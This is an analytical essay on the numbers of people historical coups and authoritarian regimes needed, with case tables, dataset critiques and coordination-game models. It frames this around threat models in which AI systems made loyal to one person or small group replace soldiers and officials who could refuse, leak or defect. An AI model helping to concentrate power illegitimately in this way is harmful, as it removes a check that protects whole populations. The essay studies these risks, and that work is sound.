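# How many people historical coups and authoritarian regimes needed

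## What is counted, and why the number of people matters

Seizing a state and keeping control of it both take people. Soldiers occupy buildings, police officers watch the population, informers report to them, and many officials keep doing their jobs. The numbers vary widely. In December 1967, about 60 paratroopers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin). In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people.

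The second figure is roughly 1,500 times the first, and much of the gap comes from the difference between the two jobs. The paratroopers had to displace one man and hold on until others accepted the result, while the Stasi had to watch some 16 million people for four decades. Historians and political scientists collected figures like these for other purposes. Researchers who study whether AI could let a few people take or keep power now use them because they suspect that needing so many people has restrained rulers.

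### Coups and self-coups

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, the political scientists Powell and Thyne compare the definitions in 14 earlier studies and define a coup as an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting head of government. This definition excludes popular uprisings and invasions, such as the one in which Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979. It includes the Iranian coup of 1953 because Iranians carried it out, although the CIA was behind it. An attempt succeeds if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed.

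Powell and Thyne count only "overt" attempts, which excludes plots and rumours. They leave these out because the large news sources often miss them and because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. This is sensible for a list of events, but it makes the data less useful for studying how many people conspiracies involve, since those that collapsed early, perhaps because too many people knew, are missing.

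A self-coup is an attempt by a sitting leader to escape legal limits on power or stay in office illegally. Powell and Thyne removed 52 of these from their list because the leader was the one acting. The difference is large for a headcount, because an officer planning a coup has to find people willing to help, while a president already has an army and a civil service and mainly needs them to carry on.

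### Why dependence on people might check power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, is the fullest recent statement of the argument. It begins by observing that even dictators rely on others, because many soldiers share military power, many employees share the power of government, and a whole workforce shares economic power.

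Those people can act against a ruler's wishes. They can refuse, and Forethought considers human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check throughout history. They can leak plans. Raising an armed force takes many workers a long time, so secrecy is close to impossible, and officials who see an illegitimate order can blow the whistle. They can bargain, because a ruler has to earn and keep their allegiance. They can also defect or decline to join in the first place, and what each person does depends partly on what they expect the others to do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same.

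Applying this argument to AI requires two further premises. AI systems would have to be able to do the work, and someone would have to build them to be loyal to one person or a small group. If both held, nobody could rely on the systems to refuse, leak, bargain or defect, and one person might be able to do what now takes thousands of willing people. Forethought does not take the second premise for granted. It expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law, particularly in the armed forces, but also expects leaders to push for obedience and crises to weaken scrutiny.

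*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a parallel claim about security forces, that even totalitarian states need people to staff them, which ties the government to the population. If a government antagonises its forces too much, or badly harms the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also use discretion over particular orders, as whole organisations or as individuals. As an example of weaker dependence, the paper cites "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and similar income more than on taxes and so can be more autonomous from their citizens. The comparison lends the argument some support, though it concerns taxpayers rather than soldiers, and oil states differ from other states in many other ways.

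The idea predates research on AI. In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) wrote that "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed", and that even a totalitarian ruler needs the secret police and its informers. She argued that a government's superiority in weapons lasts only as long as the army and police are prepared to use them. Her example was Charles de Gaulle, who travelled to Germany during the French unrest of 1968 to seek his generals' support and made concessions to get it. He would not have needed the trip if he could simply have given orders. The one exception Arendt allowed was robot soldiers, which might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased.

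Roger Berkowitz discussed that exception in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), by which time armed drones had made it less fanciful. Drones still need people to build, program and maintain them, so no tyrant becomes fully independent of others. But Berkowitz thinks that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can. If that is right, a hundred technicians are a weaker check on a ruler than a hundred riflemen, and how close people are to the violence matters as well as how many of them the ruler needs.

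The premise that machines would be loyal can also be challenged. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, accepts that people who grabbed power illegitimately needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along, and calls this need "a natural check". It asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse to help with such power grabs, as a soldier might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. On this approach, refusal could remain a check after automation, provided that developers want it, that training produces it, and that nobody with access to the system can remove it. Those are demanding conditions, and a would-be autocrat would have good reason to undermine them.

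A harder problem for the argument is that large staffs, including the Stasi's, have often obeyed their rulers for decades. The argument can still hold, because a ruler who fears refusal may not give the order, leaving no refusal to record. But if people rarely refuse, replacing them with machines removes less of a check than it seems to. Headcounts cannot settle the point, because they only give the number of people who had an opportunity to refuse. That number is an upper limit on the strength of the check, and probably well above its actual strength.

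### Kinds of cooperator

Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. So the people who take part in a takeover are a small share of the people it depends on. In the widest sense, a cooperator is anyone whose action or deliberate inaction a takeover or regime depends on, and the word covers people in very different positions.

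A core plotter knows of a planned takeover in advance and helps to plan it. An active participant takes part on the day, whether or not he knew the purpose beforehand, so a private who learns it only at the palace gate still counts. Regimes that last also have full-time staff, whose main job is with a security, propaganda or administrative body. Informers are not on the staff but report regularly to a security service under an agreement with it. A neighbour who writes one unsolicited letter to the police has made a denunciation and is not an informer. Counting such people as informers can inflate the total severalfold.

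The largest group is the people who acquiesce, meaning that they do not resist and keep doing their jobs. Nobody keeps a register of them, and fear, indifference and quiet approval look the same from outside, so the size of this group is nearly always inferred from the absence of resistance.

The 1967 coup in Dahomey shows how much the number depends on who is counted. The University of Central Arkansas' *Dahomey/Benin (1960-present)* lists two leaders, Maurice Kouandété and Mathieu Kérékou, but this is a minimum because there may well have been other core plotters. About 60 paratroopers took part. The army had 800 men at the time of an earlier coup in 1963, according to Time's *Dahomey Sounds in the Night*, and any soldier who might have fought back but did not counts as a cooperator. Time's report on the 1967 coup put the country's population at 2.3 million.

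| Who is counted | People | Residents per person counted |
|---|---|---|
| Named leaders | 2 | 1,150,000 |
| Paratroopers who took part | about 60 | about 38,000 |
| Whole army (1963 strength) | 800 | about 2,900 |
| Whole population | 2,300,000 | 1 |

The last row is only an upper bound, since it includes infants, farmers far from the capital and the deposed president. Even without that row, the counts for this single event range from 2 to 800. "Sixty men took a country" is true of the active participants, but it would be a poor guide to how many people could have stopped them.

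### The staff a ruler employs and the supporters a ruler must satisfy

Political scientists also count the people a ruler needs in another way, which gives different numbers. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) set out selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in office. If its members go over to a rival and the ruler cannot quickly replace them, the ruler falls. While they stay, they share private benefits that others do not get, such as opportunities for corruption.

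After Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for the next king consisted of 197 barons and the pope. Saddam Hussein's Iraq gave every adult a vote, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think its winning coalition was tiny, consisting of the Republican Guard and Hussein's own clan.

Staff and coalition partly overlap. Roughly speaking, a ruler pays the staff to do work and keeps the coalition content so that its members don't turn against the ruler. A Republican Guard officer belonged to both. A clerk who opens letters for the secret police belongs only to the staff, because the ruler can dismiss the clerk without consequence. An influential kinsman may hold no post and still belong to the coalition, because the ruler needs his support.

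Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reason that a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is very loyal, because the ruler can easily replace any member and a defector risks losing everything. The same logic plausibly extends to staff. A ruler may need 50,000 policemen but owe each of them very little if a million others would take the job. People the ruler needs can check his power when they act together or have scarce skills, but they have much less leverage when they act singly. AI could in principle shrink both the coalition and the staff. Forethought worries that a successful coup leader might go on to replace even the closest allies, which would remove the coalition along with the workforce.

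Headcounts of winning coalitions are hard to find. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concede that size is difficult to estimate and use an index instead, on which Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew scores 0.75, the same as democratic India. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, Gallagher and Hanson argue that the measurement is flawed and question whether the concept is useful in autocracies where no formal institutions govern the succession. Payrolls and personnel files are more reliable, so most of the usable numbers describe staff.

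### Absolute counts, staff ratios and turnover

The simplest measure is the absolute count, the number of people who did a job. It is the right measure for questions about secrecy, because each additional person who knows of a plan might talk, however large the country is.

For questions about how closely a regime could watch or administer its population, the size of the country matters, and the usual measure is the staff ratio:

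staff ratio = population ÷ number of staff

East Germany had about 16.4 million residents in 1989 and the Stasi had about 91,000 employees, or about one for every 180 residents. Fewer residents per employee means denser staffing. The ratio depends on who is on the payroll, since a security ministry may employ cooks, drivers and border guards as well as people who follow suspects.

The ratio makes sense only for work that grows with the population. Dahomey's 60 paratroopers were one for every 38,000 residents, and the same ratio in a country of 230 million would give about 6,000 men. That figure is meaningless because a country a hundred times as populous still has one president to remove. The number of people plotters need depends far more on who might oppose them than on how many people live in the country.

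Both measures normally describe a single moment, and the number of people who ever served is larger, sometimes by a wide margin. Suppose that a body keeps a constant staff of N and that people stay for T years on average. About N/T leave each year and as many new people replace them, so over L years the total who have served is

N + N × L/T

If an organization has 1,000 posts, people stay ten years on average and the regime lasts forty, 5,000 people will serve in it, counting the first 1,000 and 4,000 replacements. Comparing one regime's lifetime total with another's staff in a given year would therefore make the first look five times larger even if both had the same number of posts. Staff numbers also rise and fall, so a figure from the final year, often the best documented, can overstate what the regime needed for most of its life.

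The count at one moment is the better measure of how much labour the work required, and so of how much a machine would have to replace. The lifetime total is closer to the number of people who at some point had the chance to refuse or to talk.

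## How many people took part in military coups

Participants in a coup are harder to count than members of a secret police force because historians have no payroll to consult. The plotters, and later the prosecutors, are best placed to know how many people took part, but they have reasons to give a misleading number. Most figures come from interviews, memoirs, trials and newspaper reports on single events, and they usually cover only the soldiers who took action on the day of the coup.

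### What the coup datasets contain

Political scientists have counted the coups themselves. Powell and Thyne narrowed 2,141 possible events from earlier lists to 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) covers 471 attempts. The largest list is the *Coup d'État Project* of the Cline Center at the University of Illinois. Version 2.1.3 had 1,000 events up to 2023, and version 2.2.2, from February 2026, has 1,161: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies.

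New coups explain only part of that growth. According to the Cline Center's version history, 113 of the 161 extra events came from a second look at other researchers' material, including 66 events that Powell and Thyne had considered and rejected. The number of conspiracies rose by 37%, while the number of successful coups rose by less than 7%. So researchers mostly agree about which coups succeeded but disagree about which other events belong on the list. Marshall and Marshall (2016) describe their own list similarly in its codebook, *Coup d’État Events, 1946-2015*. They are confident that they have all the successful coups, less sure about the failed ones, and doubtful about the plots.

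None of these groups lists the number of participants among the things it records. Powell and Thyne's article covers dates, perpetrators and outcomes. An earlier version of the Cline data, described by Peyton, Bajjalieh, Shalmon and colleagues (2023) in *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset*, has 22 variables, eight of which concern what happened to the deposed leader, such as house arrest. Marshall and Marshall record the names of leaders and the number of deaths.

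Newer datasets have added detail about who led coups. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) covers the identity and goals of coup-makers and their relationship to the ruling regime. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) sorts the leaders of 474 coups into civilians and junior, mid-ranking and senior officers. A leader's rank roughly indicates how many soldiers they could command, but it can't replace a count of participants.

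The lists of leaders are not a reliable count of core plotters, because when nobody clearly led a successful coup, Marshall and Marshall enter the new head of government as its leader. For the 1967 coup in Dahomey, Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* lists Colonel Alphonse Alley, whom the coup-makers installed as head of state, and leaves out Kouandété and Kérékou. For Sierra Leone in 1968 it lists Siaka Stevens, a civilian politician who came to office after soldiers had carried out the coup. The list also seems to contain plainer errors. It places a coup by Dahomey's General Soglo in the Central African Republic, on the day he took power in Dahomey, and gives the same two Guineans as leaders of plots in 1969 and 1984.

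The evidence on numbers therefore comes from individual cases, and it is not enough to calculate the average size of a coup or to tell whether larger plots succeed more often than smaller ones.

### Eighteen cases

Several of the best-known counts come from *The Barrel of a Gun* (1970) by the South African journalist Ruth First, who interviewed participants and witnesses on visits to Africa between 1964 and 1968. The two Haitian cases come from the coup appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, which has short narratives of failed attempts.

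The numbers of core plotters in the table below are minimums, because they mostly cover named leaders. "Conventional" marks a figure that histories and news reports commonly repeat but whose origin is unclear, so it deserves less trust than one from a named author. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| Coup | Core plotters | Active participants | Size of army | Share of army | Outcome | Basis and quality |
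|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congo 1960 | 1 named | 200 | in disarray | – | succeeded | First; fair |
| South Vietnam 1960 | 2 named | about 3 paratroop battalions and other units | – | – | failed | conventional; units, not people |
| Togo 1963 | 1 named | some of 626 veterans | 250 | – | succeeded | First; size of group unknown |
| Dominican Republic 1965 | – | about 1,000 | – | – | president removed; civil war followed | conventional |
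| Ghana 1966 | – | 500, plus police | 10,000 | 5% | succeeded | First; fair |
| Dahomey 1967 | 2 named | 60 | 800 (in 1963) | 7.5% | succeeded | First; fair |
| Sierra Leone 1968 | about 12 | more than 12 | one battalion | – | succeeded | First; fair for the plotters only |
| Haiti 1970 | 1 named | 118 | 6,400 (in 1977) | 1.8% | failed | *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*; good |
| Chile 1973 | 4 junta members | all services, under orders | – | – | succeeded | no usable count |
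| Liberia 1980 | 17 | 17 or more | – | – | succeeded | conventional |
| Suriname 1980 | 16 | 16 or more | – | – | succeeded | conventional |
| Spain 1981 | 3 main leaders | about 200 in parliament, plus troops in Valencia | – | – | failed | conventional |
| Haiti 1989 | 4 | – | – | – | failed | *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*; good for the plotters only |
| Soviet Union 1991 | 8 | about 4,000 in Moscow | about 4 million | 0.1% | failed | conventional |
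| Comoros 1995 | 1 named | about 30 mercenaries, plus local allies | – | – | failed | conventional |
| Equatorial Guinea 2004 | 3 named | about 85 | – | – | failed | conventional, from arrests |
| Turkey 2016 | – | 8,651 | about 577,000 | 1.5% | failed | military's own count |
| Mali 2020 | 5 colonels | – | – | – | succeeded | no usable count |

The number of active participants ranges from a few dozen, perhaps fewer, to nearly 9,000, and the coup with the largest counted force failed. The small coups that succeeded were in countries with very small armies, and the table includes only coups whose participants someone counted, so it doesn't show that small coups work better.

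Only five cases have figures for both the number of participants and the size of the army. The two successful coups, in Ghana and Dahomey, involved 5% and 7.5% of the army. The three failed coups involved less than 2%. This is consistent with the share of the army mattering more than the absolute number of participants, but five cases are far too few to establish a threshold. Two of the army sizes are also from the wrong year.

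### Coups by small units

Military coups in Africa "usually involved only a few hundred troops", according to Baynham's *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa* (1986). He cites 500 soldiers out of 10,000 in Ghana, 200 men in the Congo and 60 paratroopers in Dahomey. He notes that scholars had once expected little political trouble from African armies because the armies were so small.

Baynham probably took these three numbers from First, who gives the same ones. Her book appeared 16 years earlier, the wording is close, and neither author gives a reference for the numbers. The two accounts are therefore best treated as one source. First was a careful journalist who had talked to people involved, and she warned that much about these events was "still controversy rather than record".

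Each number also excludes some participants. In Ghana, the figure of 500 covers only soldiers, but the police also took part, and their commissioner helped form the new government. Since the police could presumably have opposed the coup, their cooperation may have mattered as much as that of several hundred soldiers.

The figure of 200 is a fair count of the men who marched in the Congo's coup, but the operation also relied on foreign money and foreign officers. Joseph Mobutu, the army's chief of staff, took the capital within months of independence, after the army had mutinied and fallen apart. According to First, no one else in the city controlled as many men. Four days before the coup, the United Nations had given him five million francs to pay the army, and a Moroccan general serving with the UN helped him build a loyal force of paratroopers.

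Sierra Leone in 1968 is the most extreme case. First writes that perhaps a dozen men, mostly privates with a few non-commissioned officers, struck at two barracks at the same time and then announced that they had arrested the entire officer corps, which numbered a little under 50. A dozen people could hardly have rounded up and held that many officers in two places. Armed soldiers stopped First at a roadblock in Freetown that night, and she watched others search the neighbourhood for officers. Her figure counts the people who started the coup. Many more plainly took part before morning, and the rank and file, who had grievances over pay, seem to have joined quickly.

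The counts for Liberia and Suriname in 1980 probably have the same defect. They cover the soldiers who became famous as founders of the new regimes, 17 in Liberia and 16 in Suriname, so they are little help in estimating how many others drove trucks or guarded gates.

The men who carried out Togo's coup of 1963 came mainly from outside the army. France was demobilising African soldiers, and President Sylvanus Olympio refused to take 626 Togolese veterans into the national army, which then had only 250 men. A group of these veterans surrounded his house and shot him. There were two and a half times as many aggrieved veterans as soldiers who might have protected the president, but First does not say how many of the 626 took part. Afterwards the army grew to 1,200 men, and Étienne Eyadéma, a former sergeant among the attackers, eventually became head of state.

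All of these figures were possible because the armies were small. Sierra Leone had a single battalion, and First describes one barracks in the capital as the country's only centre of power. In such a state, 60 or even a dozen soldiers can be a sizeable share of everyone who is armed. Comparable cases would be hard to find in a country with dozens of garrisons, and these counts come from coups concentrated in a single decade and region. Africa as a whole had 169 of the 457 attempts in Powell and Thyne's data.

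### When the high command gives the order

When generals stage a coup, it is unclear whether to count the subordinates who follow their orders. In Chile in 1973, the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police formed the junta, and their subordinates mostly carried out the takeover as they would have carried out any other operation. Either four people or tens of thousands would be a defensible count.

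Suppose a general confides in ten colleagues and then orders a brigade of 3,000 into the capital. The coup has 11 core plotters and roughly 3,000 active participants. If he orders in a second brigade, the number of active participants doubles, but he may need only one more plotter, or none. The number of active participants shows how many troops he could command, and is almost no guide to how many people he had to persuade.

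A sergeant lacks a senior officer's authority over troops and must win over nearly everyone he uses. A coup from below with 60 participants may therefore involve more willing recruits than a coup from above with 3,000. Senior officers are the largest group among the coup leaders Eschenauer-Engler and Herre studied, but junior and mid-ranking soldiers make up a substantial share. For many coups, then, we could learn little about recruitment from a count of participants, even if one existed.

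Turkey in 2016 falls between these types. The chief of the general staff did not join, and the plotters took him captive. But officers below him gave orders to people who were not part of the plot. The Turkish military put the number of participants at 8,651, of whom about a third were conscripts and cadets. Many of them later said that their officers had told them it was an exercise. They still count as active participants, so the total is a poor measure of how many people had agreed to overthrow the government.

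Rank does not guarantee obedience. When Sierra Leone's ruling party lost the election of 1967, the army commander, Brigadier Lansana, tried to keep the defeated prime minister in office, but several of Lansana's officers arrested him and took power themselves. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the eight men on the plotters' committee included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They formally commanded millions of people and sent roughly 4,000 troops into Moscow, but the coup failed.

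In Haiti in 1989, four officers abducted the ruler, General Prosper Avril, and drove him to the airport to deport him, but his presidential guards rescued him there. The attempt collapsed when the general the plotters had offered the presidency turned it down. The core plotters are unusually well identified, and even the ages of three of them are known, but there is no count of the soldiers who helped.

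First describes another route, in which politicians hand power to the army. In 1958 Sudan's prime minister, himself a former brigadier, asked the army commander to rescue his government by suspending parliament and banning the parties. The army did so and then removed him. The commander may have needed hardly any plotters, because the order came from the lawful head of government. Takeovers by leaders already in office are an even clearer case of orders coming from a lawful authority.

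The coups of the 2020s have added little evidence about the number of participants. In Mali in 2020, five colonels led the junta, soldiers captured President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, and officers of the National Guard protected foreign embassies but otherwise took no part. Accounts of this coup and later ones in the region generally give the leaders and units involved, but seldom the number of soldiers. A unit's full strength is a poor estimate of that number, because some of its soldiers may have been on leave, posted elsewhere or unwilling to take part.

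### Mercenary expeditions

Attacks by foreign mercenaries are not strictly coups. Powell and Thyne excluded 18 events in which mercenaries or foreign governments were the main actors, though Marshall keeps some of them. These attacks are still useful here because mercenaries travel together and states often catch them together, which makes them easier to count than soldiers who leave one barracks and return to another.

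In March 2004 Zimbabwe arrested about 70 men with their aircraft in Harare, including the British mercenary Simon Mann. Equatorial Guinea, their apparent destination, arrested about 15 more under Nick du Toit. Marshall lists Mann and du Toit as leaders, together with Severo Moto, an exiled politician from Equatorial Guinea. The total of about 85 is fairly solid, but the main force never arrived, so nobody knows whether that many men could have taken the country.

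In 1995 the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, a small island state, with about 30 men, found local allies and captured the president. He surrendered after French troops arrived in far greater numbers. Marshall records three deaths.

The 1970 attack on François Duvalier's regime in Haiti resembled these expeditions, although the attackers belonged to the country's own forces. Colonel Octave Cayard took three coastguard ships and shelled the presidential palace on and off for two days, apparently hoping that others would rise. Nobody did, and he sailed to the American base at Guantánamo with 118 crewmen. The US embassy later estimated that the navy had about 400 men, so Cayard may have had nearly a third of it. But the army had about 5,800 men, so his crew made up less than 2% of the regular forces, and Duvalier also had a separate militia.

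It is also unclear how many of the 118 were willing rebels, since sailors had to go where their ships went. All but one sought asylum in the United States, which might suggest that they believed in the rebellion, or only that they expected to be punished at home.

### Have a few battalions been enough?

Forethought claims that a few battalions have been enough to carry out a coup when they could hold off other forces. If a fraction of the armed forces has been enough in the past, someone who controlled only the automated part of a future military might be able to seize power, and the danger would begin well before machines had replaced every soldier.

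A battalion usually has 300 to 1,000 soldiers, so a few battalions would be perhaps 1,000 to 3,000 people. The claim that a few battalions have been enough for a coup is correct, and if anything overstates the number needed. Ghana's 500 soldiers would fit into a single battalion, and the forces in Dahomey and the Congo were smaller. About 1,000 soldiers arrested the Dominican Republic's leader in 1965 while most of the military waited to see what would happen.

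Some coup attempts involving several battalions have failed, so a few battalions may not generally be enough. In South Vietnam in 1960, about three battalions of paratroopers, with other units, surrounded President Ngo Dinh Diem's palace. His guards held out long enough for two loyal infantry divisions to reach Saigon, and the rebels surrendered. In Turkey, the equivalent of ten battalions or more took part, and the attempt was over by the next day.

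In January 1964 soldiers of the First Battalion in Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, arrested all their officers, and the Second Battalion mutinied later the same day. They wanted better pay and the removal of their British commanders. Marshall counts this as a failed coup, while First calls it a pay strike on the verge of becoming one. The army had little besides these two battalions, and the government survived because British troops intervened at its request. Apparently, rebels can include most of a country's army and still be defeated by foreign troops. A month later French forces reversed a coup in Gabon.

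These failures are consistent with Forethought's claim, which applies only if the battalions can keep others from intervening. But that condition matters more than the number of battalions, because almost any force, whether 60 men or three battalions, will succeed if nobody who could stop it tries to. The cases support the weaker claim that plotters have not needed to control most of the army, but they do not show what fraction or number would be enough in a given country.

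Whether a coup needs a certain number of soldiers or a certain fraction of the army matters a great deal when the army is large. Ghana's coup involved 500 soldiers, or 5% of the army. In an army of 500,000, 500 soldiers would be 0.1%, while 5% would be 25,000 people. It is hard to tell from history which measure to use, because none of the successful coups in the table with both figures took place in an army of more than 10,000. Applying "a few battalions" to a major military power is therefore a large extrapolation.

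### Why the counts are unreliable

People who win a coup have reasons both to overstate and to understate how many took part. During the coup, they want to seem irresistible. The radio announcement in Ghana in 1966 declared that "the Ghana Armed Forces, in co-operation with the police" had taken power, although by First's count 95% of the soldiers had not taken part. Years later, the winners may prefer to say they belonged to a small and daring group. First remarks that Ghana's officers published prolifically, while losers rarely get to publish at such length. One of these officers, Colonel Afrifa, drew criticism for the detail in his account after a lieutenant followed much the same pattern in a failed coup.

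Governments that survive a coup also report numbers that serve their own interests. Claiming that many people took part helps them justify a wide purge, and officials can later accuse old rivals of having joined the plot. Marshall and Marshall warn that allegations of plots usually involve weaker legal procedures. In some cases there may have been no plot. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* has a separate code for attempts that a leader may have staged. It applies when he is the only source of evidence and his opponents accuse him of staging the attempt to remove rivals.

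A government can also want the number to be small. The Turkish military counted 8,651 participants and noted that they were only 1.5% of its personnel, which was reassuring for an institution whose loyalty was in doubt. Over the following years, the Turkish state dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, most of whom no one had seen taking part in the coup. Using the dismissals to measure the coup would overstate the number of active participants more than tenfold. The military's count is a much better measure, but the military had a stake in the result.

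The fame of very small successful coups causes a subtler error, which is to overestimate how often tiny plots succeed. Authors retell the story of sixty men overthrowing a president for decades, but if colleagues report the sixty a week beforehand, the plot may get a paragraph in a local newspaper, if that. When Powell and Thyne checked earlier lists, they found no evidence for 171 of the supposed coups and no overt attempt to seize power in another 167. Some of these were presumably real plots that never got going. If 100 groups of a dozen soldiers had tried to seize power and three had succeeded, historians would know a great deal about the three, so the famous cases are consistent with a very low success rate.

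The number of participants also depends on when they are counted. Soldiers who refuse to commit themselves at midnight may be enthusiastic by morning, and a count made then will be much larger. Few accounts give the time at which their figure applies. This may explain why different accounts attribute the same coup to a dozen men or to an army, even if neither figure was made up.

Failed coups sometimes leave more reliable counts of participants. Cayard's men arrived at Guantánamo by ship and asked for asylum, so American officials had reason to count them. Zimbabwe had the passengers of a single aircraft in custody and could count them too. Nobody had a similar reason to count Ghana's 500 soldiers, and the round number suggests the figure is an estimate.

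## Why small forces succeed, and what limits the size of a plot

The 500 soldiers who took part in Ghana's coup of 1966 would probably have lost a fight against the other 9,500, and Dahomey's 60 paratroopers would have had little chance against several hundred soldiers. Both groups won because the rest of the army did not fight. So to explain small coups, we mostly need to explain the behaviour of people who took no part in them.

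### Coups as coordination games

Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that coups are coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted by the political science site Good Authority). An officer who learns at dawn that soldiers have surrounded the palace may have views about who should govern. But backing the loser could end his career or his life, so he mainly wants to know who will win. That depends on what his colleagues do, and they are wondering the same about him. If they all expect the coup to succeed, they join it or keep out of its way, and so it succeeds, but it would fail if the same officers, with the same weapons and opinions, expected it to.

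*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes the two older accounts that Singh rejects. The first treats a coup as a battle. Its best-known proponent is Edward Luttwak, author of *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*. He stresses speed, secrecy and tactical skill, and assumes that the more competent side will win. Singh replies that both sides want to govern the country afterwards, so neither wants to wreck it in a civil war, and the side that seems to be losing usually gives up. The second account treats a coup as an election in which only officers vote, with each side trying to persuade the undecided that its cause is right. Singh objects that officers often back a side they dislike.

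Luttwak and Singh disagree less than they seem to. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, interprets Luttwak's handbook as describing a small group that seizes power quickly and a government and population that quickly accept it. Luttwak's plotters therefore need acquiescence as much as Singh's do, and Luttwak and Singh differ mainly over how plotters get it.

### When an officer will join

Suppose that an officer gains G if he joins a coup that succeeds and loses L if he joins one that fails. Standing aside counts as zero. If he believes that the coup will succeed with probability q, joining is worth qG − (1 − q)L to him on average. He joins if this is more than zero, which means that

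q > L ÷ (G + L)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, he joins when he thinks the plot is more likely to succeed than fail. If failure means a firing squad and success only a promotion, the loss might be nine times the gain, and he would need to be more than 90% sure of success.

Treating the payoff from neutrality as zero is a simplification, because the winners may punish people who stayed out. If an officer who stays neutral loses S when the coup succeeds, the chance of success he needs to justify joining falls to L ÷ (G + S + L). With G at 1, L at 9 and S at 5, it drops from 90% to 60%. Officers who would never have volunteered may therefore join once they think staying neutral is dangerous.

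Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, start from the same payoffs and reach the same threshold, then work out what happens when everyone applies it at once. In their model, a coup succeeds if the share of people who join at least equals the regime's strength, and each person has a slightly different impression of that strength. When these impressions are very accurate, the coup succeeds only if the share it needs is no more than G ÷ (G + L).

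This result follows because a person who is exactly undecided has no idea whether his colleagues are more or less optimistic than he is, so he treats every level of participation, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. If the coup needs a share s of the potential participants, he puts its chance of success at 1 − s, and he joins only if that exceeds L ÷ (G + L). With equal gains and losses, coups that need less than half of the potential participants can succeed. If the loss is nine times the gain, only coups that need less than a tenth can.

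Baker and colleagues note that laboratory experiments have given models of this type only limited support. They also had no headcounts to test the result on, so they used descriptions in Powell and Thyne's data, treating broadly supported coups as large and conspiratorial ones as small.

A simpler example shows how much can depend on one person. Suppose an army has ten equal units, one of which the plotters control, and each commander takes the share of units already in revolt as the chance of success. The other nine commanders have thresholds for joining of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 85%. In a second version, the only change is that the commander with the 25% threshold has one of 35% instead.

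| Units in revolt | Believed chance of success | Lowest remaining threshold | Result | Lowest remaining threshold, altered version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | another joins | 5% | another joins |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | another joins | 15% | another joins |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | another joins | 35% | nobody joins |
| 4 | 40% | 35% | another joins | – | – |
| 5 to 9 | 50% to 90% | 45% to 85% | one joins at each step | – | – |

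In the original version all ten units end up in revolt, but in the altered one the coup stops at three and presumably fails. Yet the average threshold of the nine commanders rises only from 45% to about 46%, and a survey the day before would have shown hardly any difference. The change in the one commander need not be large either. If he stands to gain 3 and lose 1, his threshold is 25%, and it reaches 35% when the possible loss rises to about 1.6.

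False beliefs can restart the process. If the seven commanders still holding back come to believe that six units have already joined, they put the chance of success at 60%, and four of them join. Seven units are then actually in revolt, and the other three follow one by one. Singh calls this "making a fact", and it is why he emphasizes what each side broadcasts during a coup.

This army is unusually sensitive to small changes because its thresholds are evenly spaced. In a real army, many commanders might share a threshold, and they would not all hear the same news at the same time. Still, the example suggests why nearly identical plots can end very differently, and why the number of soldiers at the start is a poor predictor of the outcome.

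### Singh's evidence

Singh spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. In the Democracy Paradox podcast episode *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he said he talked to participants for around six hours each and then to people who knew them. He thinks they were willing to talk partly because coups seemed at the time to be a thing of the past.

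Orbach reports that most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They cited self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers, whose lives they did not want to waste on a lost cause. Many also feared civil war. Singh says military officers are haunted by the example of the Spanish Civil War, which began with a coup that neither succeeded nor collapsed.

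This testimony is useful but probably a little flattering. "I wanted to avoid bloodshed" is more comfortable to say years later than "I believed in the dictator" or "I was frightened". Singh found motives very hard to establish. Some plotters convinced him that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic, but he then discovered that they had begun plotting years earlier, when the situation was very different.

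Singh's statistical evidence comes from the 471 coup attempts he counted between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He groups them by their leaders' rank: the top, usually generals; the middle, from majors to colonels, who command the fighting units; and the bottom, from enlisted men to captains. Coups from the top succeed more often. Singh argues that generals, unlike captains, have the connections and standing to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded.

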